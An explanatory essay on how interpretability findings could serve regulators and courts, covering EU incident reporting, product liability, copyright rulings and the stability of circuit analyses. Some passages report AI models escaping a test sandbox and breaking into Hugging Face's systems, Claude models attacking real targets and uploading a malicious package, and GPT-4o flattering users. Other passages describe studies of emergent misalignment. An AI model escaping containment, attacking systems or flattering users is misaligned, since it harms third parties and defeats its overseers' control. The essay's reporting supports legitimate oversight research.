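The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code as copied by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists nine things a company must report. One is "a root cause analysis", which has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". The chapter mentions the inputs and any failure of the safety measures as factors. An internal feature could presumably count too, but the code prescribes no method of analysis, and companies only have to report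 to the best of their knowledge. They must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but it can leave out the root cause. The analysis is due in the final report, within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. In November 2025, the European Commission published a form for these reports that follows the code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it does not use the words "root cause". The accompanying draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a box for "possible root causes". A provider could answer that question with "faulty software update".

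The causal link that triggers a report is between the system and the harm. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, which is the but-for test again. One of the examples is a credit scoring system that wrongly flags someone as unreliable, after which a lender refuses the loan. The bank can apply the test without knowing why the model misread the statements, by correcting them and running the applications a second time.

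A single wrongful refusal would probably not be reportable anyway. The draft limits reportable infringements of fundamental rights to those that interfere with the rights significantly and on a large scale, such as a scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. But the error might well qualify if the file format that caused it came from an online bank that many recent immigrants use.

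Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates to the components involved and anything that makes the events harder to reconstruct. Activation patching on a saved copy should not require notice, since it changes the model's activity during one run and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Retraining the model and overwriting the old version would destroy the evidence that a mechanistic investigation needs, but the rule only requires the provider to tell the authorities first. It doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the old weights, so an authority that wants them should probably ask for them on the day it receives the report.

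*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 as the date this reporting duty starts to apply to the uses listed in Annex III. The wording is open to the same dispute here as it is for Article 86, which is in the same chapter of the Act. But it's hard to see how a provider could report on a high-risk system before the rules that make it high-risk apply.

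### The evidence behind the 2026 reports

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the company's findings, bases its account of the causes on the models' written reasoning, actions, outputs and training records. It mentions no analysis of their internal activity.

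OpenAI also let in three outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. They had six days to go through more than a thousand long transcripts, as Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, so they couldn't examine its internals.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said before its researchers began investigating that a proper investigation should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. It said investigators should be able to run the models, search the training data and ideally retrain a model without parts of that data. These questions are mostly about a model's history. Retraining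 without part of the data tests a cause by ordinary experiment, without interpreting any features.

Anthropic's inquiry is the exception. Several of its Claude models had reached the real internet during security tests, and in one incident a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and used interpretability tools and its own models to work out what had happened. In September 2026 Anthropic named two recurring causes: biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

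So at least one incident report in 2026 rested partly on internal evidence. It's less clear how much that evidence contributed, because a careful reader might find both causes in the transcripts alone if the models wrote down their reasoning truthfully.

The inquiry does show how much can depend on the diagnosis. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that in July Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to a misconfigured test, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. If the misconfiguration had been the only cause, correcting it would have been enough. But a model that discounts evidence against its assumptions could also cause trouble in a correctly configured test, or when a customer uses it.

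American politicians have so far asked for much the same material that the outside researchers received. In a 2026 letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered questions about the task prompts and what the models' reasoning traces show.

### A flattering model and a malicious one

Two OpenAI publications from 2025 explain misbehaviour in different ways, and comparing them makes it easier to see how useful each kind of explanation is to an authority.

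On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the fault to the model's training. Training rewards a model for responses that score well on several signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

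The question is clearly why this version flattered people when the previous one did not. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The post reports no experiment in which the company retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The explanation is plausible, but an authority would have to take it largely on trust.

The second publication, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), is about emergent misalignment. Other researchers had discovered this phenomenon when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it also became malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang and colleagues got the same result by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked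 for ways to make money quickly.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after this training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and went through the following steps:

1. They gave both versions the same 44 questions and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 most promising features and steered the original model with each, to see which made it malicious.
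3. They kept the ten that did so most strongly, and checked that steering the other way made the badly trained models behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most.

The most influential feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Their explanation is that the model had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice made the model more like them in general.

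Steering can give misleading results, as it may have done with Gemma's racial signal, where the researchers added up to 40 times the normal difference. The evidence is better here because the feature's activity also rose without steering in the badly trained models that misbehaved, and lowering it reduced the misbehaviour. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, the rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. But the feature wasn't the whole cause. Models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature matched any of these patterns.

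Later work supports the general idea. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the texts behind these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any bad training and compares its effects with those of random patterns of matching size. This makes it harder to argue that the pattern is just a by-product of the misbehaviour.

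*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival description. It suggests that bad training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, but the mechanistic measures that could test this have yet to be developed.

### Which explanation tells an authority whether the fault will recur

Neither does so fully, but the persona finding comes closer because it gives an authority something to measure in the next model. The account of the flattering model only suggests what the company should avoid.

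The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000. Three hundred bad answers (5%) raised the toxic persona's activity substantially, while tests of the model's behaviour still found no misalignment. Those tests showed mild misalignment once 1,500 of the answers about health were bad, or 4,500 of the answers about code. A supervisor who monitored the feature would have been warned well before one who relied on the behaviour tests.

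However, a model trained with 300 bad answers passed those tests, and an authority would struggle to justify ordering its withdrawal. Requiring more testing and looking at the training data would be sensible.

Further training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to correct the malicious model's behaviour. A similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well against the malice, but the model repaired that way remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. If the persona was in the model before the bad training, as the later work suggests, a repair probably suppresses it without removing it, so another careless update could bring it back.

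All of this depends on knowing which fault to look for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because the misbehaviour was already known and simple to provoke, and the extra training was brief. Their study doesn't show that the toxic persona has anything to do with flattery. An authority worried about flattery could test each new version for it before release, as OpenAI started doing after the withdrawal. That test would detect a recurrence from any cause with much less effort, though it couldn't predict one.

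There is also some direct evidence against expecting too much of interpretability tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models and tested which changes to the prompts altered it. AI agents then had to predict the results. The agents that could use tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than those that only read the transcript. Their task was almost the same as predicting whether a fault will return under slightly different circumstances. The tools may do better when the transcript reveals nothing, as with the 300 bad answers, but an authority should ask for evidence of that before it pays for them.

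The investigator would want both kinds of explanation for the bank's file-format error. The training records might show that the network had not been trained on any statements in that format, which suggests adding some to the training data. A mechanistic finding might show that the network was treating the closing balance as monthly income, which suggests checking other formats where the two figures are next to each other.

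### Liability when nobody can explain the product

An investigator can leave a cause undetermined, but a court hearing a damages claim has to decide who pays. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, deals with opaque products by changing what the injured person has to prove. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under its 1985 predecessor.

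The woman the bank refused can't use it. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and a recital makes clear that purely economic loss and discrimination are not enough by themselves. The Commission proposed a companion law to ease the burden of proof in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Suppose instead that a woman with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses. She photographs her meal and types in the carbohydrates from the packet, and a neural network combines the two. One evening the app recommends 14 units, when 4 would have been right. She injects all 14 and wakes up in hospital.

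She still has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive make this easier. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes this if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the app was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

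The provision that matters most for opaque models applies even when the manufacturer has disclosed everything. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant can show that a defect or a causal link is *likely*, the court must presume it. A recital gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant doesn't have to explain what about the system makes the proof so difficult.

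The directive does not require anyone to explain the model. If nobody can, the manufacturer bears more of the risk, because it has a harder time resisting a presumption when it can't say what its product did. That gives it a reason to invest in finding out. The new American credit rule does roughly the opposite, since a lender that never looks for a racial proxy is safer than one that finds it.

### When a mechanism would help the manufacturer

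The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose it has already admitted one defect, which is that a brand logo in a photograph makes the network overestimate the carbohydrates. The woman's photograph contains the logo, and this defect would produce an overdose like hers, so the court presumes that the logo caused her injury.

The manufacturer thinks the cause was the carbohydrate figure she typed, not the logo. The packet listed 40 grams, but she had typed 140, and the app recommends one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. The manufacturer's experts run the network on her original entries, but replace the logo feature's activity with its activity on a photograph without a logo. The recommendation stays at 14 units. They then change the typed figure to 40, and the recommendation falls to 4 units.

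Together, these results are a good answer to the presumption about the logo. Only the patch needed access to the network's internals, since changing the typed figure is an ordinary input test. The experts could also have blurred the logo, but blurring may disrupt the network in other ways, which the patch avoids. The patch isn't conclusive either, because overwriting one logo feature might leave the dose unchanged if a second feature has the same effect. When researchers disabled the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, for example, other heads copied the name instead. A new photograph of the same meal without the packet would be a useful check.

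The manufacturer may still lose. A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the woman can argue that an app given a photograph of a small salad should have flagged the figure of 140 grams. Her argument is about how the app behaved, so explaining why it behaved that way is no defence. The explanation might even help her if the experts' analysis shows that the network estimated 40 grams from the photograph and then didn't use the estimate.

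Evidence of a mechanism therefore helps a defendant most when the parties dispute which cause was at work, and much less when the defendant wants to show that a product was safe. Manufacturers may also have to disclose the analyses they carry out. A court can make them compile or classify evidence they already have, but the directive doesn't clearly allow it to order a new study of the network.

Interpretability could also weaken one of a manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although countries may restrict this defence. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own engineers' ignorance of a method. The more researchers publish ways of detecting faults that behaviour tests miss, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona,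 the harder it becomes to argue that a defect could not have been discovered. A court would presumably first ask whether the method works on that kind of product.

### Whether a model contains a song or a photograph

Copyright cases raise the question of whether a model contains a protected work, which is different from why it made one decision rather than another. A loan model could contain the full lyrics of a pop song without them ever affecting a refusal, just as Gemma represented race without using it to decide. Evidence that settles a copyright claim may therefore be of no use in explaining a decision.

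Two courts reached opposite conclusions on this question within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data, and OpenAI's models had returned them in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that their parameters only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and held that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been matched by chance. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this amounted to copying them. The court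 held that this was so even though the words existed in the models only as numerical probabilities and somebody had to enter a prompt to read them.

No one had to find the songs among the model's parameters. Suppose a model was trained on German text and pop songs but not on a certain lyric, and that it predicts each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption. Its chance of producing 25 words in a row correctly is 0.5 to the power of 25, or about 1 in 34 million. Once a tester has made sure that the model isn't searching the web and that the prompt doesn't supply the words, the output is excellent evidence of what the model contains.

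The High Court in London had ruled on a narrower claim on 4 November. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that this had happened in the United Kingdom. The rest of its main copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy", the model, into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible such as a model could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of Getty's photographs or had once contained one. She found that the model never had.

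She relied on expert evidence about how such models learn and on Getty's acceptance that the model's weights do not store the photographs. This is plausible because the model is small relative to its training data. An early version of Stable Diffusion had about a billion parameters and learned from roughly two billion images. At four bytes per parameter, that leaves two bytes for each image, enough for two letters of text.

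There can be exceptions to an average, though. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), tested 350,000 of the images that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and recovered near-copies of about a hundred. So the model held only a tiny fraction of its training images in a form that anyone could extract. Getty's case did not depend on showing that any of its own photographs were among them.

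The two rulings therefore conflict less on the facts than they first appear to. The Munich court had outputs that matched particular songs, while the London court had an agreed general account of how a model works. The rulings differ more on the law, because the Munich court treated a text as contained in the model if people could extract it, while Smith asked whether the weights store or reproduce the work.

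Neither ruling was necessarily final. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court announced it, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling. In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

Mechanistic findings could matter more under the English approach. If analysts could show that a particular set of weights reproduces one photograph and does little else, it would be hard to argue that the model stores only general patterns. Under the Munich approach, these findings would mainly help where outputs are missing or ambiguous, for example because a filter blocks lyrics or because an output resembles a song without repeating it. Even then, a court could first take the simpler step of ordering the company to let an expert prompt the model with the filter turned off.

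## Whether two experts would give the same account

In Getty's case, the London court could rely on a general account of image models that both sides accepted. In a dispute over a refused loan, each side would probably hire its own analyst. If two competent analysts gave contradictory accounts of the same network, a judge would have little reason to believe either. A supervisor would have the same problem with a document that another expert would have written differently. Conflicting accounts would also count heavily against the view that only the internals show the actual reasons for a decision. One researcher has now measured how often such conflicts arise, though only for one small model.

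### What expert readers are owed

Applicants are entitled to a plain explanation, but some other readers must be given more technical material. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Under point 2(b) of Annex IV, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the documentation must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, along with the key design choices and the rationale for them. A circuit could supply part of the general logic, for example that a network lowers the score when it detects a reminder fee. It couldn't supply the rationale for the design choices, which is the sort of thing Selbst and Barocas want companies to record. Under point 2(e), the provider must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the outputs. A tool that displays the features active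 on an applicant's file could be one of them.

Articles 13 and 14 are about the deployer, here the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". That phrase is probably the closest the Act comes to mentioning interpretability research. A provider could offer Shapley values rather than a circuit, but a circuit might be better at exposing an anomaly such as the Talvi rule.

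These duties don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Even then, the Act lets the provider of a credit scoring system assess its own compliance, so a second analyst may see the documentation only if something goes wrong.

American bank regulators have a closer equivalent of a second analyst. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective experts who are independent enough to disagree and influential enough to get a model changed. Banks should also check that a model's design is sound. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A circuit could count as such a measure. An expert challenging the model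 wouldn't have to reproduce the circuit, but would surely want to know why another method had produced a different one.

However, the guidance has little force. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. Researchers have developed circuit methods largely on language models, so the guidance leaves out many of the models they understand best. A network that only outputs a credit score still seems to fall within it. In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the OCC, one of the other agencies, announced a plan to request information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

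Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) address financial regulators in general in *Managing explanations*, a paper written for an institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. A Swiss commentary, cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, takes this to cover both how a system works and why it produced its result. A circuit could help explain either. The paper also lists weaknesses of existing explanation techniques, which Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* summarises. The same doubts apply to circuits. Explanations may misdescribe the decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or fail to hold for other cases, and there is no established truth to check them against.

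### Fifteen thousand ways to look for one circuit

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts who choose different but defensible settings would file the same statement under the AI Act. It used GPT-2 small and one of the tasks researchers have studied most thoroughly, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

Software can now search for circuits automatically, but the analyst has to set it up first. Mahale varied seven choices:

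- how to score the importance of each connection;
- what to substitute for the activity outside the circuit;
- which altered sentences to use as the contrast;
- how to measure whether a circuit is good enough;
- how strict to be about that;
- how to word the prompts;
- which random sample of prompts to use.

Every option came from a published implementation, so an analyst could defend any of them. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement for the technical documentation. The main version of the statement describes the circuit as lying mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed.

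Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of combinations that lead to statement c, and N is the total. Suppose ten analysts study a network, and five write "early layers", three write "late layers" and two write "middle layers". The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69. So 31 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree.

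In the real experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. Nine different statements appeared, so the rate could not have been much above 89%. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, was that the circuit is distributed and lies mostly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies mostly in the late layers. If two analysts picked their settings at random, there would be a 23% chance that one filed the first statement and the other filed the second.

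Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file such a statement only if most of the defensible settings lead to it. The loosest version of the rule requires 80% of settings, about twice the share that produced the most common statement. A simpler statement, designed for the person affected by a decision, begins with the part of the input that mattered. Its coarsest form had only two possible versions, but 39.5% of pairs of settings still gave different ones, and only 72.9% of settings gave the more common version.

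### How much of the disagreement to believe

A regulator could require all analysts to make one of these choices in the same way. Mahale calculated how much that would help.

| What analysts must do alike | Pairs of statements that differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Contrast sentences | 70.9% |
| Scoring of connections | 70.2% |
| Substitute for activity outside the circuit | 70.1% |
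| Measure of circuit quality | 59.4% |
| Size of circuit | 27.5% |

The last row differs from the others because size was a result of the seven choices, not one of them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's scheme. A third of the circuits contained 10 of them, while more than a quarter contained 10,000. Two analysts who filed such different circuits would notice immediately that something was wrong. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and leaving size out of the statement, lowers the flip rate to 27.1%. Mahale had decided beforehand that anything above 20% would be too unstable, so the statements still fail, but by much less.

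The circuits led to different statements in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same size, so the methods do find something real.

However, that lower figure is an average of two very different results. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same statement, while the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at every size from 10 to 2,000. The agreement among the largest circuits is not very reassuring, because random sets of that size also always led to one statement. Analysts who look at circuits that large will all report that the computation is spread across much of the network, and the supervisor will learn almost nothing from that. A rule that rewards agreement could therefore encourage companies to file vague statements. Mahale's rule would also let the company declare which settings count as defensible, although it would have to cite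 support for each.

The smallest circuits have the opposite problem. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. If accuracy means preferring the right one of two names, the worst circuits did little better than chance, and a careful expert presumably wouldn't file one. The threshold also left an uneven mix of circuits. It removed 52.3% of the combinations overall, but only 0.3% of those that measured quality by comprehensiveness (whether the behaviour breaks down without the circuit), compared with 78% of those that measured whether the circuit was sufficient by itself. For both reasons, two careful experts would probably disagree less than 73.2% of the time.

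We also can't tell whether the result holds beyond one old model and one task. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, a small model of a different design, but had not run it by August 2026, and no result seems to have appeared since. The experiment tested how the model handles a type of sentence in general, which is closer to the supervisor's question than to the applicant's. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on explanations of single decisions.

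### Several correct accounts of one network

Mahale's analysts disagreed because they used different settings. Analysts can also disagree when they apply the same standard perfectly, because more than one account may meet it.

Suppose the bank trains a tiny network to flag an application for review when exactly one of two documents mentions a debt. One analyst reports that the network checks whether *at least one* document mentions a debt and whether *both* do, then flags the application if at least one does but not both. Another reports that it checks whether *only the first* document mentions a debt and whether *only the second* does, then flags the application if either is true. Both procedures give the right answer in all four cases. One would expect examining the network to show which procedure it uses.

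Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute this function. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. When they varied the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

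Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. Networks that had to learn several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, so a language model that does thousands of things might also allow fewer. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should have to show that it does.

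A court may have no reason to care about the difference. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the model does. Both accounts of the bank's flag meet that standard, because under both the applicant can remove the flag by correcting whichever document is wrong, and nothing else about them would matter to her.

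The choice would matter if the case depended on an internal step. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that illustrates this, although they use it to compare definitions of a minimal circuit. The network has two yes-or-no inputs and six parts, and its output always equals the second input. The first input could stand for the applicant's sex and the second for whether she missed a payment. One part reads the missed payment directly. Another reads her sex, and a third records whether the two inputs differ. Combining these last two parts cancels out her sex and leaves the missed payment.

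The single part and the pair each reproduce the network's output exactly, and neither would do so if anything were removed from it. The bank's expert could therefore testify that the network relies on the payment record alone, while the applicant's expert could testify that it processes her sex, and each could support the claim with a circuit that meets both conditions.

Changing her sex on the application resolves the disagreement if the output stays the same. The network processes a protected characteristic that doesn't affect the decision, as with the racial signal in Gemma. The judge could also prefer the smaller circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is enough reason to dismiss a different explanation.

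### When different circuits do the same work

Two circuits can also look different and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found good evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words were, then extracted 75 circuits.

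Rare and common words gave circuits with different connections, but even two searches with equally common words shared only 39% to 79% of their connections, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found with only one group of words helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with the group they came from. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks that did use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, which shows that the tests could find one.

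If this were true of circuits in general, Mahale's analysts would mostly be describing one mechanism in different words. Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the circuits got the same sentences right. They scored 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The number is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Small circuits with near-chance accuracy will agree only by chance, whatever they share with the full mechanism. The most accurate circuits gave the same answer on about 92% of sentences, and their kappa is low because their few errors fell on different sentences. This could happen if each circuit captured the same mechanism but missed a different minor part of it.

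The two studies may have reached different results because they varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept to one search method and changed the words, although they repeated the main analysis with two other methods. Mahale changed the method in seven ways. Analysts who agree on a method beforehand will probably differ over details but agree about the computation. A supervisor could therefore prescribe a method, including the size of circuit to report. A court would find this harder, because each side chooses its own expert.

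Bayat Makou and colleagues also suggest repeating the search several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. They warn that some researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component involved, including connections that the search rejected, which can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If an expert says that a circuit is 95% accurate, the other side should ask which connections the test kept.

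Their study doesn't cover differences between features inside a component, which is where a lawyer would most want agreement. Two analysts might agree that the same attention heads produced a refusal and still disagree about whether those heads responded to a reminder fee or to the word "overdue".

Mathematical proof can settle a narrower dispute, over whether a circuit closely matches the full network. Analysts usually check this by comparing the two on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that the two stay close for every input within a small range around the samples. Circuits from the usual method passed this stricter test in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits from their own method passed every time and were only slightly larger. The proofs took three to fifty minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for the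 usual method.

So far this works only for small image networks that recognise things like digits and traffic signs, because verification is still too slow for the largest models. A proof doesn't make a circuit unique, as the example with the applicant's sex shows. But a proof would stop two experts from arguing about whether a circuit behaves like the network it is supposed to explain.

### Assumptions that experts leave out

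When experts disagree, a judge can at least ask what each assumed. An analyst who infers a circuit from activation patching assumes that the circuit includes every important route to the output, that patching did not activate a route that is normally inactive, and that the chosen measurement captures the behaviour in question.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such assumptions in ten prominent papers. Six discussed them in part, four did not mention them, and none had a section that set them out. Half treated a good test score, such as a circuit's success at reproducing the model's output, as enough to support a causal claim.

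This sample was hand-picked, and one person coded it. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a larger sample had a section on assumptions, but the coders worked from abstracts and basic details, which are unlikely to reveal such a section. They are also slightly hard on the study of Mary and John, which did report that backup heads can take over when the main ones stop working. Still, their proposal would suit an expert report in court. They propose that an author who makes a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if one were false.

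*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen without agreed standards. Two research teams published contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, and both papers passed peer review. A third team later found that each explanation was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare, but a court would have had to decide before that third paper came out.

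Lan and colleagues want researchers to collect criticisms, failed replications and partial results on a public platform and develop auditing guidelines from them. So far they offer only high-level examples of these, and advise against relying on any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

### Whether explanations from inputs are more stable

A fair assessment of mechanistic findings has to compare them with the alternatives, and input-level explanations are also unstable. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit data, switching to a different comparison group changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of refused applicants. LIME relies on random samples, so it can give different weights when the same analyst runs it twice.

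The 32% and Mahale's 73.2% are not comparable, though. The first comes from changing one choice, while the second comes from changing up to seven at once, including some changes that few careful experts would make. The statements also differ, since one gives a reason such as a recent delinquency and the other identifies a region of a network. A regulator would need an experiment that runs both kinds of method on the same credit model with a similar range of settings, and nobody seems to have done this.

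The more important difference may be what the analysts disagree about. Two people who calculate exact Shapley values for the same applicant and model will get the same numbers once they agree on the comparison group. The choice of group has a legal meaning, so lawyers can argue about it. Regulation B's commentary already accepts two comparisons.

Two people who search for a circuit with identical software and settings should also get the same result. But when Mahale's analysts all had to use the same contrast, the flip rate fell by only about two percentage points. Most of the disagreement came from other choices, such as how to measure a circuit's quality. A lawyer could recognise the meaning of some of these choices, such as whether to test if a component was enough to produce a refusal or if the refusal would have happened without it. Others have no legal meaning, so no statute could help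 a judge decide, for example, whether to replace the activity outside a circuit with zeros or with averages.

Input-level explanations are also much easier to check. Anyone with access to the model can rerun it without the missed payment, and they won't need an expert to tell them whether the bank's explanation is true.

### Expert evidence in an American court

American federal courts test expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which was tightened in December 2023. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether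 the relevant scientists generally accept it. *Kumho Tire* (1999) extended the judge's duty to check reliability to technical experts of every kind. No court seems to have applied these tests to a mechanistic finding yet.

Suppose a rejected applicant sues an American lender for discrimination, and her expert makes two claims about the lender's neural network. The first is that her score rose from 460 to 500 when the expert replaced one feature's activity on her file with the value it takes when only the postcode is changed. The second is that the network identifies Black applicants through a circuit in its late layers and lowers their scores.

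The first claim should do fairly well under *Daubert*. It reports an experiment that the lender's expert can repeat on the same file and weights. If the two experts get different numbers, one of them has made a mistake that the other can look for. Mahale's results don't count against a claim like this, because it doesn't depend on an automatic search for the whole circuit.

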